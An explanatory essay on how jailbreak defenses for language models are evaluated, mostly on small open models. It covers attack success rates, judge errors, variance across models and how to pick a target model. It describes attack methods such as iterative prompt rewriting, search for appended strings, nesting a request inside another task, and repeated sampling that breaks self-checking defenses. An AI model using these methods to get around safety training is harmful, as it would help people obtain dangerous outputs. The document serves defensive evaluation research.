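# Testing jailbreak defenses on one small open model, and whether robustness grows with model size or capability

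## What a defense evaluation measures

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model carry out a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse, in a stage called safety training. Researchers defend against jailbreaks with further training, changed prompts, or filters on the model's inputs and outputs. To show that a defense works, they compare the results of attacks on a model with the defense and without it. The model under attack, called the target model, is often a small open-weight one. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and then inspect or retrain the model. "Small" here means roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

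Researchers still test defenses on small models. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a defense, takes its main results from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. Three models is more than usual, since researchers design and validate most jailbreak defenses on a single model, according to Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. Many of the models that people use every day are far larger, and whether we can learn anything about them from a result on a small model depends on what the test measured.

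### One evaluation from start to finish

A test starts with a list of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510, based on the usage policies of several AI companies. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, so that evaluators can detect a defense that refuses everything.

An attack then turns each request into one or more test prompts. In PAIR, a widely used attack, a second language model rewrites the request, reads the target's answer and tries again. Another attack, GCG, appends a string found by automated search. The target answers each prompt, and a judge (a classifier, a language model or a person) marks each answer as harmful compliance or not. Mazeika and colleagues' judge counts an attempt to comply as a success even if the answer is wrong, such as a malicious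 program that would not run. This keeps a weak model from looking safe merely because it is incompetent.

The share of successes is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a target model *f*, a defense *d* and test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f,d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(f_d(x_i)\big)$$

Here *f*<sub>d</sub> is the target with the defense in place, and the judge *J* returns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. Run the same test with no defense and the result describes the model's base robustness: the lower the ASR, the more robust the model. The defense effect is the difference between the two runs:

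$$\Delta(f,d)=\mathrm{ASR}(f,\text{no defense})-\mathrm{ASR}(f,d)$$

Helm and colleagues also score defenses by this subtraction. Others, including Luo and Han (2026) in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, divide the difference by the undefended ASR to get a percentage reduction. The two methods can make the same result look very different. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 10% to 5% are both reductions by half, but the first is a drop of 40 percentage points and the second a drop of 5.

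The formula also leaves open what counts as one success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can change the ASR. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a hundred tries, an attacker who draws 392 answers and needs only one harmful answer will succeed about 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, drew 50 answers to each at a very random setting, and got an ASR of 83%. The difference in ASR between a defended and an undefended run is therefore meaningful only if the attacker gets the same number of tries in both.

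A judge's mistakes affect the measured ASR. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers the judge catches and *u* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the measured ASR will on average be *t*α + *u*(1 − α). If *t* and *u* are the same in the defended and undefended runs, the measured effect of the defense is on average (*t* − *u*) times the true effect. With *t* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.2, a true effect of 40 points shrinks to 28. The distortion can be worse if the judge's error rates differ between the runs, as they may well do. When Luo and Han labeled answers by hand, the HarmBench judge agreed with them on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% of answers from defended ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

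### Equal robustness, unequal effect

Suppose two models, A and B, are each attacked with the same 100 disguised harmful requests, and 60 attacks succeed on each. The defense is an instruction to check whether a request would cause harm before answering it. With the defense, model A usually recognizes the harm and refuses, so only 12 attacks succeed. Model B also makes the check and often concludes that the request is harmful, but it answers anyway, so 58 succeed. The defense effect is 48 percentage points on A and 2 on B. A researcher who tested only one model would publish the defense or drop it depending on which model they chose. The undefended ASR wouldn't help them predict this difference, because it is 60% on both models.

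A defense can also have the same effect on two models with different base robustness. For example, it could lower the attack success rate from 80% to 50% on one model and from 40% to 10% on another, a drop of 30 points on each.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports something close to the first case in real tests of a self-checking defense on four target models. Without the defense, the attack's coverage, a count of the harmful behaviors it elicited, was nearly the same for every model, ranging from 95 to 98. With the defense, it ranged from 12 to 59. According to the paper, such a defense is only as strong as the target's disposition to act on its own verdict, which is what separates A from B.

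An older pair of results is harder to interpret than it looks. In Chao and colleagues' tests, the PAIR attack succeeded on 69% of requests against Vicuna, an open model, and 71% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With SmoothLLM, a defense that runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt, the success rate fell to 55% on Vicuna and 5% on GPT-3.5. But the defended runs reused prompts found earlier against the undefended models. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, should let most of PAIR's fluent prose through. In the same experiment, it left the success rate on Vicuna at 69% but cut the rate on GPT-3.5 to 17%. Some of the drop on GPT-3.5 may therefore come from reused prompts failing on a second try, regardless of the defense.

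The most dramatic contrast, which also has the weakest support, comes from *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). They had a model paraphrase each prompt before answering it. ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. They used only 20 prompts per model, so the rise amounts to two extra successes. Their judge for this experiment searched for stock refusal phrases and missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. This error affected Llama-3.1-8B heavily, so part of its 45% may be refusals counted as successes. They call the result provisional, and it should be treated that way until someone repeats the experiment with more prompts and a better judge.

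### Where a defense sits

Mazeika and colleagues divide defenses into model-level ones, which change the model, and system-level ones, which add safeguards around it. Safety training is the usual model-level defense. Adversarial training also trains the model on attacks made against it. For their version, R2D2, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 500 steps on a pool of 180 attack prompts. GCG kept updating the pool as the model changed, and the training pushed the model away from complying and toward a fixed refusal. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against PAIR and other attacks unlike GCG.

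System-level defenses don't change the model's weights. They include rewriting the user's prompt, filtering it before the model sees it, and filtering the answer before the user sees it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes an input filter called erase-and-check, which deletes stretches of the prompt, runs a safety filter on what remains, and blocks the prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. Mazeika and colleagues classify safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text a developer places ahead of the conversation) as model-level defenses, but it seems more natural to group them with filters, because they change no weights and anyone who deploys the model can add them. Luo and Han divide defenses more finely, into six stages: training, input guard, input modification, intervention while the model generates, output refinement and output guard.

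The position matters because defenses differ in how much they depend on the target model. A separate input filter blocks the same prompts whatever the target, but its effect still varies between models because blocking a prompt that the target would have refused anyway does not lower the attack success rate (ASR). An instruction in the system prompt works only if the target follows it. The self-reminder, an instruction that tells the model to refuse harmful requests, cut ASR by an average of 18% in Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and by 80% or more in Niloy and Rahaman's on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks and judges also differed, so these results don't show how much of the gap is due to the models.

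ASR can also fall because a model has started refusing everything. Helm and colleagues tested a defense that adds one example of a refused attack before every prompt. By their keyword judge, the models' compliance with harmless requests dropped from 73% to 41%, and on attacks held back from the tuning, the gain in safety roughly equaled the loss in usefulness. An evaluation should therefore report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside any defense effect. *TERM* reports it with two sets of harmless prompts.

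### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how each small change to a prompt would shift the model's answer. GCG relies on this. An attacker with black-box access, as in PAIR, can only send prompts and read answers. Some attackers have intermediate access, such as also seeing the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. White-box attacks can also reach closed models indirectly. GCG succeeded on Vicuna 80% of the time. When Chao and colleagues tried the strings it had found there on two OpenAI models, the strings worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

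Anyone can mount a white-box attack on an open-weight model, so a black-box test of one may understate what a determined attacker could do. Base robustness is also always relative to a particular attack. In the same benchmark, PAIR succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat on 0% of requests, while another attack, built on a hand-tuned template and random search, succeeded on 90%. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and found an average ASR of 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that changing the settings of a single attack exposes vulnerable prompts that the best single setting misses. An attack tuned to the defense, called an adaptive attack, may do better than all of these, which is why Chao and colleagues treat results from reused prompts as only a lower bound on the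 worst case.

### Size, capability and training

Model size is the number of parameters. Capability is how well a model does on general benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in knowledge and reasoning. Size helps capability, but so do the amount and quality of the training data and the methods used, and a recent 8-billion-parameter model can outscore a much larger one from a few years earlier. Safety training is a further ingredient, and developers can apply a lot of it or very little to a model of any size. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about equally large, yet Niloy and Rahaman got an ASR of 62% on the first and 29% on the second with the same 250 prompts. (The judge here was a language model that they had not yet checked against human labels.)

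Across the models that companies release, size, training data, safety work and training methods tend to improve together. A developer that can pay for a very large model can usually pay for more data and safety work too, and has more reason to do the safety work on a flagship that millions of people will use. Newer models also benefit from newer methods. Comparing an old 7-billion-parameter model with a new, much larger one therefore can't show which of the four factors made the difference. Comparing sizes within a model family, meaning models of one developer and generation, removes some of the confusion because their training is usually similar, but the larger models are normally more capable too.

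### Two questions that get confused

Whether one small test model can represent others depends on how Δ(*f*, *d*) changes as *f* changes. The literature more often examines whether robustness rises with size or capability, which concerns ASR(*f*, no defense). Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between robustness and size within model families. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), a study of 59 small models and two larger ones, links robustness to training data, training techniques and capability, but hardly to size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable model in each of three series was mid-sized.

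People understandably cite such findings to defend using a small test model. If size makes no difference to robustness, a small model seems as suitable for testing as a large one, and it is much cheaper to attack. The evidence is also readily available, because benchmarks routinely attack dozens of models as released, whereas measuring the defense effect means attacking every model again for every defense. Helm and colleagues needed about 1.5 million model queries, at a cost of roughly $1,000, to test how one kind of defense carried over between models.

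But that conclusion doesn't follow. Models A and B were equally robust without the defense, yet it helped only one of them, and the same could happen if A had 8 billion parameters and B had 400 billion. The study of 59 small models supports this, since it also found that prompt-based defenses protected some of those models but not others. Proof that larger models are more robust would not settle the matter either, because a defense could still take the same number of points off each model.

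Base robustness limits the defense effect. If a model's undefended ASR is 5%, even a perfect defense can lower it by only 5 points. Luo and Han ran into this limit when their pilot attacks on the strongest proprietary models almost all failed. They measured their defenses mainly on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, partly because those two were easy to break.

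## What a test on one model can and cannot show

Luo and Han had good reason to test on models that were easy to break, but their results may not apply to other models. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to claim.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those numbers are facts about the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment helps patients in general is an inference, which holds only if the trial patients resemble other patients. Calling the treatment superior also requires a judgment about what counts, since it may have worse side effects or cost far more. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to attack success rates, treating the attacks and requests in a test as a sample from a larger population. The same reasoning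 applies to models, so testing a defense with a thousand prompts on one model is a bit like testing a drug on one patient and taking a thousand blood samples.

### Four claims about a defense

A test on one model is enough to show that a defense can be broken. SAGE, the self-checking defense tested in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tells the target model to assess each request before answering it. Its developers reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average, across many attacks and model families. *Depth, Not Breadth* combined two known attack techniques, allowed 100 tries per request, and got harmful answers to 59 of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B. SAGE therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a patient attacker, even if it works well on other models. A failed attack on one model proves much less about a defense, because the attack may have been weak or the model may have resisted it without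 the defense.

**"Defense A beats defense B on this model."** One model is enough here too, because the claim is only about that model. Both defenses start from the same undefended ASR, so it cancels out when we compare their effects on a model *f*:

$$\Delta(f,A)-\Delta(f,B)=\mathrm{ASR}(f,B)-\mathrm{ASR}(f,A)$$

A researcher can therefore compare the two defended runs directly, as long as the requests, the judge and the attacker's number of tries are the same. The danger is that readers drop the words "on this model". *Depth, Not Breadth* also tested SelfDefend, which asks a separate model whether each request is harmful. These are the numbers of requests, out of 100, that the attack broke at least once in 100 tries:

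| Target model | No defense | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 59 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 | 12 | 21 |

SelfDefend beats SAGE by 38 requests on Llama. SAGE is ahead by 9 on Gemma, and the two are about even on Qwen. Chance could account for much of the 9-request gap, but not for the difference between Llama and the other two models. Someone who had tested only on Llama would have seen a wide margin and recommended SelfDefend.

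**"This defense works on models of this kind."** "This kind" might mean open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Supporting this claim requires testing several such models and reporting both the average effect and how much it varies between them. *TERM* provides at least some evidence of this sort, since its defense had a higher average success rate than seven others on three models from different developers.

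**"It will protect a frontier model."** Testing more 8-billion-parameter models would improve our estimate for models of that size, but frontier models, the most capable of their time, are outside that range. To support this claim, we would need a test on a frontier model, good evidence about how the defense's effect changes with size and capability, or a reason to think that the defense hardly depends on the target model.

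### Why researchers test on one model

Open weights are a strong reason to use a small model. GCG requires them, and so do some defenses. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that reads the target's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, at the last token of the prompt. A classifier then uses them to decide whether the prompt is an attack. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models because they don't have access to the internals.

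Open weights also make a test repeatable, because anyone can download the same file years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may replace it at any time. Mazeika and colleagues avoided closed models as judges because such models "can change under the hood without warning" and may be gone within a year. Closed models pose the same problem as targets. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), a study of an automated attack, lists as a limitation that developers keep updating their models and may fix the weaknesses the attack exploits.

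Defenses are easier to compare when they are tested on the same model. *PIArena* (2026) is a platform for testing defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Its default target is the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct, though larger models are available. If every new defense is tested on the default, readers can compare its score with those of older defenses. *OI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a related attack called option injection, compares a defensive system prompt, a safety-trained model and further training, all on Qwen-3-8B. Using the same starting model is particularly useful when a defense involves retraining, because otherwise it would be hard to tell what the training had added.

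Legal limits also restrict which models can be tested. Biroli (2026) left frontier models out of *Escaping Alignment*, a study of attacks that retry many variants of a prompt, because testing them would have taken more computing power than was available and was "against the terms of service of proprietary models". This explains why the study used only open models, but it wouldn't have justified using only one. Biroli tested five, from three families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

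Terms of service, white-box access and repeatability are all reasons to choose open models, but they don't justify testing only one, since there are many. The only reasons to stop at one are cost and the wish for a shared target, and a set of three or four models could be shared just as well. *Jailbreak Mimicry* used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for its main evaluation. Its additional tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed significant differences between model families, and the paper concludes that "systematic evaluation of additional models is needed to establish broader generalizability".

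### What the attacks cost

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one test prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-center GPU made by Nvidia. HarmBench has 200 standard requests, so one run over all of them takes

$$200\times 20\ \text{minutes}=4{,}000\ \text{minutes}\approx 67\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

Measuring a defense's effect against an attacker who adapts to it takes two GCG runs, one on the undefended model and one on the defended model, or about 133 GPU-hours. Comparing five defenses takes six runs, or 400 GPU-hours, which is about 17 days on a single A100.

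A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly ten times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter one, so if GCG needs the same number of steps, one run would take about 667 GPU-hours. The model also doesn't fit on one GPU. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 140 gigabytes, and the largest A100 has 80. Two A100s could hold the weights, but GCG also needs memory for gradients and for the many candidate prompts it tries at each step, so four is more realistic. Even if splitting the work across four GPUs added no overhead, one run would take about a week, and the comparison of five defenses about six weeks.

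GCG itself doesn't seem to have become much faster in the following year. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports about 3 seconds per GCG step on an A100, so 400 steps take about 20 minutes. Defenses that retrain the model also take a lot of compute. R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues' adversarial training method, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, and a researcher would have to repeat that training for every additional model.

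Attacks that only send prompts and read answers need less computing power. *TERM* ran its experiments, including seven attacks on each of its three main models, on a single A100. *Depth, Not Breadth* drew 10,000 answers for each combination of target, attack and defense, and one of its targets was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, stored at reduced precision to save memory. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defenses with its own experiments, made more than 48,000 attack attempts on open and closed models of many sizes. Researchers can also save money by first checking whether each defense setup leaves the model useful and attacking only the setups that pass, as Luo and Han did.

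Limited compute is therefore still a good reason to run GCG and retraining on only a few models, but it hardly justifies using just one model to test a prompt-based defense against black-box attacks.

### How much models differ

Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on seven small models from different developers. The models' average attack success rates ranged from 44% for Llama 2 7B to 74% for Yi-6B, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The success rates of individual attacks varied much more across models. PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 94% against OpenChat, with a standard deviation of about 34 points across the seven models. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers never worked on Llama 2 7B and always worked on Gemma 7B.

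The exact success rates are somewhat suspect. GCG had almost no success on six of the seven models, including 0% on a Vicuna model, although Chao and colleagues got 80% on Vicuna with the same attack. This suggests that Mia and colleagues ran a weak version of it. Even so, the PAIR results alone show how misleading a single model can be, since the attack would have looked weak to a researcher who tested only Llama 2 and nearly unstoppable to one who tested only OpenChat.

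Families differ in their training data and safety training, among other things, so we should expect some variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much variation remains when the training is the same. They pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 datasets. The three differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The researchers then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared which prompts broke which models.

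Two models from the same pretraining run broke on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. For models from different runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81. It was only slightly lower, at 0.78, when the data also differed. Of the pairs from different runs on the same data, only 27% had the same most successful attack template, out of 91 tested. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the other model about a quarter of the time.

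Average robustness was steadier than this. A single model's ASR typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 points, much less than the spread between families that Mia and colleagues found. The 3.4 points are also only approximate, because Chang and colleagues' judge missed many refusals. It put the average ASR at 53%, while an audit of its labels implied about 28%. Chang and colleagues tested no added defenses, and none of their models had more than 1 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment at 7 billion would take a great deal of compute. They cite a project in which each pretraining run of that size took about 15,000 A100-hours.

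Still, the result should worry anyone who develops a defense on one model. Developers naturally look for the attacks that work best on that model and adjust the defense until those attacks fail. If the best attacks depend on the training run, the defense may fix only weaknesses specific to one set of trained weights.

A defense can also depend on a quirk in how a model responds to it. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused 97% of the time under SAGE, but Llama-3.1-8B treated the assessment as one more task to complete and refused only 33% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* also tested two changes to the wording of SAGE's instructions that were expected to strengthen it, and both weakened it in every comparison. One of them raised the number of broken requests from 69 to 84 on one target, from 22 to 67 on another, and from 8 to 64 on a third. If a defense is this sensitive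 to wording, its developers will probably keep the wording that works best on the models they have.

GUARD-SLM has to be fitted to each model it defends. Mia and colleagues train its classifier on the model's own activations, using the layer where it best separates attacks from harmless prompts, so a classifier trained on Mistral's activations can't simply be moved to Llama. A test on one model would show that the fitted classifier works on that model. Learning whether the method works generally requires repeating the fitting on other models, which Mia and colleagues did on three.

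This problem affects defenses less when the decision to block is made outside the target model. When *Depth, Not Breadth* had three target models screen their own answers, the share blocked was 56%, 19% and 74%. When a separate model screened the requests instead, the share was between 81% and 82% for all three targets, so one target would have been enough to measure how much such a filter blocks.

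### More prompts cannot replace more models

Researchers who want a more precise result often add prompts. This helps with only one of two sources of error. Suppose we want the average ASR for models of some kind, and we test *M* of them, chosen at random, with *n* randomly chosen prompts each. The variance of our estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{M\,n}$$

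Here σ<sub>model</sub> is the standard deviation of the true ASR across models, and σ<sub>prompt</sub> is the standard deviation of outcomes across prompts on one model. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term, while adding models shrinks both.

Take an invented spread of 15 points between models and an ASR near 30%. Each prompt either succeeds or fails, so σ²<sub>prompt</sub> is about 30 × 70 = 2,100. With one model and 100 prompts, the variance is 225 + 21 = 246, and its square root, the standard error, is 15.7 points. Other designs compare as follows:

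| Models | Prompts per model | Total prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.6 |

Testing one model on 1,000 prompts instead of 100 reduces the error by 0.6 points, and no number of prompts can bring it below 15 points. Spreading the original 100 prompts over ten models cuts the error by more than half. If the attack is GCG and the models are of similar size, this takes no more GPU time, since the time depends on the total number of prompts. However, ten prompts are far too few to learn anything about a particular model, someone has to set up ten models, and a defense such as R2D2 would have to be trained ten times.

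Chang and colleagues' data illustrate the first term. Averaging over three base models instead of one reduced the standard error from 3.44 points to 1.99, which is 3.44 divided by √3.

The formula also works for the defense effect, if we replace each model's ASR with the effect on that model. The spread between models may then be very different. In the table above, SAGE's effect was 37 points on Llama, 81 on Qwen and 85 on Gemma, a standard deviation of about 27. SelfDefend's was 75, 78 and 76, a standard deviation of less than 2. Three models give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation, and SelfDefend's effect was consistent partly because all three models were almost equally vulnerable without a defense. But the contrast is large, and a test on one of these models would have been a very good guide to SelfDefend's effect on all three but a poor guide to SAGE's.

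Someone who tests only one model can't know which case they are in, because estimating the spread between models requires dividing by *M* − 1, which is zero for one model. Papers may still report a confidence interval, but it covers only the variation between prompts. With 100 prompts and an ASR of 30%, that interval is about ±9 points. If the model is supposed to represent others, and the spread between models is 15 points, the interval should be about ±31 points.

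Testing three models is better than testing one, but it still doesn't give a precise average. Three results give a poor estimate of the spread, so a standard 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 2, which gives about ±39 points in this example. The formula also somewhat understates the uncertainty, because researchers choose popular models rather than random ones and usually run the same prompts on each, so an unusually easy or hard set of prompts affects all the results together. Three models can still reveal a large difference, as they did for SAGE.

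### The appeal to studies of model size

Some people cite research on model size to defend testing on one small model. The quote that best suits their argument comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and wrote that "robustness is independent of model size".

But the finding is about base robustness, so it doesn't settle how much a defense adds. The finding itself is also in some dispute, as *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) describes the evidence on size and safety as mixed.

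Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rate (ASR) was stable within model families but differed greatly between them, and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. Niloy and Rahaman found much the same thing on a smaller scale. ASR was 18% on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and 62% on Mistral-7B. If training matters that much, a Llama model is a poor substitute for a Mistral model of the same size. These studies give some support to testing on small models, but they suggest using several from different families rather than just one.

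*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) shows why it is risky to assume that findings about models without defenses also hold for models with them. It found that, without safety training, greater size did not guarantee greater robustness. People cite this sort of result to support testing on a small model. But with adversarial training, larger models needed fewer training examples to benefit, and their protection often carried over better to a new kind of attack.

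## How to choose the model

A good test model refuses plain harmful requests but can carry them out when it complies. Attacks succeed on it often enough that a defense has something to stop, but not so often that a partial defense makes no visible difference. Other researchers have published results on it, it is fairly recent, and its license and size allow the planned attacks. These conditions can conflict. For instance, the newest models have the fewest published results and may resist most of the usual attacks without an added defense.

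### Refusing plain requests

A jailbreak defense protects a model's refusals, so the model needs to refuse harmful requests in the first place. An easy check is to send it the harmful requests with no jailbreak and count how many it answers. A model that answers more than a few is a poor choice.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* measures how often the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1% of them, but the 0.5-billion one refused only 55.6%. Of the sizes tested, only the 3, 7 and 14 billion models refused more than 90%. The judge counted any response that didn't answer the question as a refusal, so if the smallest model sometimes wrote nonsense, its true refusal rate was even lower.

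If a model answers 44 of 100 plain harmful requests, a defense that adds a one-line instruction to refuse harmful requests might stop 30 of those answers. The defense would appear to have a 30-point effect, but it would only have added refusals that a better-trained model already gives, and it might do nothing against jailbreaks.

The study avoided this problem by scoring attacks only on requests that the model had refused before the attack. This is a good rule for any test, but it doesn't make very small models suitable. The 0.5-billion-parameter model would be scored on only a little over half of the requests, probably the most obviously harmful ones, so its ASR would be hard to compare with that of a model scored on nearly all of them.

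Running the check is better than choosing a model by size, because refusals come from safety training. Three billion parameters is therefore not a universal minimum. In *TERM*, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 blocked 95% of jailbreaks with no added defense, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 blocked 73%.

One answer per request may not be enough for the check, either. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each harmful request 100 times, unchanged, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. Even by the stricter of their two judges, the attack success rate (ASR) was 50%. The plain request should get as many tries as the attack.

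The condition doesn't apply when the defense is the model's safety training. Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2, an adversarial training method, to the base version of Mistral 7B rather than a finished chat model. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without adversarial training.

### When incapacity looks like safety

A model can also fail to do harm because it lacks the ability. If the judge counts only working malware as harmful, a weak model that writes broken code looks robust. A defense that only damages the model's abilities would also look effective.

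Mazeika and colleagues mostly avoided this by counting attempts as successes. But for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they checked whether the answer contained the text. ASR rose in the largest models only on these requests. They suspect that the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text. Someone who saw only the copyright results might have concluded that small models were safer.

Judging whether a model attempted the request reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a model that can't understand a disguised request won't attempt it. A judge can also count too many answers as successful attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, the average ASR was 96.0% when judged by a search for certain keywords and 2.7% when judged by a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, which take the quality of the answer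 into account. Small models often write badly in such languages, so some of the gap may come from answers that neither refused nor helped.

Reading a sample of the answers that the judge marked as safe can help show whether a model is too weak. If many of them are confused answers rather than refusals, the model probably can't do what the requests ask. Testing the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as writing an ordinary script instead of malware, also helps.

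### Room to measure a change

When attacks rarely succeed on the undefended model, a floor effect can hide a defense's benefit. If they succeed on 8 of 200 requests (4%), a defense that stops half of them lowers the success rate by 2 points. The 95% interval on that difference is about ±3 points, so the test can't rule out that the defense had no effect.

More requests would help, but it takes a lot of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁ at the usual 5% significance level, each run needs roughly

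$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

requests, if we treat the two runs as independent. For a fall from 4% to 2%, that is about 1,140, more than twice as many as HarmBench contains. For a fall from 50% to 25%, also a reduction by half, 55 are enough.

*SoK* compares 16 defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had an ASR of only 2.51% with no defense. The percentages fit a set of about 200 prompts, so the undefended model failed on about five. The self-reminder lowered the ASR to 2.01%, or one prompt fewer, while SmoothLLM raised it to 8%. Five defenses reached 0%, but two of them refused every harmless request in the over-refusal test, and a third refused 88%. When the undefended ASR is this low, ranking defenses by ASR can put those that refuse nearly everything at the top.

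*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) similarly warns that if an attack rarely worked on Google's Gemma 4 12B before a defense, a low ASR afterward doesn't show that the defense worked.

An undefended ASR of 98% can hide much of a defense's effect, even though it leaves 98 points of room for improvement. Rates this high often come from giving the attacker many tries. If each try succeeds half the time and the attacker gets six tries per request, at least one succeeds on 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98% of requests. A defense that cuts the success rate per try to 35% lowers this only to 1 − 0.65⁶ ≈ 92%. Because of this ceiling effect, a 15-point drop per try becomes a 6-point drop in ASR.

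With 100 requests, the 6-point effect has an interval of about ±6 points, so a study could easily miss it. Averaging over all 600 tries instead gives an effect of 15 points, with an interval of about ±6 points if the requests are equally hard. Luo and Han define both measures, and a researcher can calculate both from the same answers.

A ceiling can also hide differences between models. The undefended small models in *Depth, Not Breadth* looked equally vulnerable, but the attacker had 100 tries per request. If all requests are equally hard, a 4% success rate per try is enough to break 98% of them. So one model could have been several times easier to break on a single try than another. A ceiling matters less when the defense is strong, because a drop from 98% to 20% is obvious however we score it.

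An average ASR can hide individual attacks that almost always fail or almost always succeed. *TERM* ran seven attacks on Qwen2.5-7B without a defense, and their ASRs averaged 59%. But AIM, a fixed role-play template, succeeded only 8% of the time, while ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and hides it inside another task, succeeded 97% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, AIM succeeded 43% of the time and ReNeLLM 63%. An undefended ASR between 20% and 80% on each attack is a reasonable target, though the exact cutoffs are arbitrary.

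### The early Llama models

Some popular test models are already unusually robust to jailbreaks, which leaves little room for a defense to show improvement. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) attacked 29 models with four methods in which another language model writes the prompts. They compared the highest ASR that any attacker reached on each target with the target's MMLU-Pro score. Most targets followed a common trend, but four early Llama models (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B) were far more robust than their scores predicted.

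Panfilov and colleagues suggest different reasons for the two generations. Llama 2 is known to refuse even some harmless requests. Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training, which may protect it against these particular attacks. Both explanations are hypotheses, since developers rarely disclose how much safety training they do. The tests may also have slightly favored Llama 2, because every target received the system prompt Meta wrote for Llama 2. Later Llama models fit the trend again.

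A defense tested on one of these four models could look worse or better than it would elsewhere. If PAIR almost never succeeds on Llama 2, no defense can lower its success rate much, and more adversarial training may add little to a model that has already had some. A self-checking defense might look unusually good on Llama 2, because the model needs only a slight push to refuse. Over-refusal is also harder to judge when the model already refuses harmless requests without the defense.

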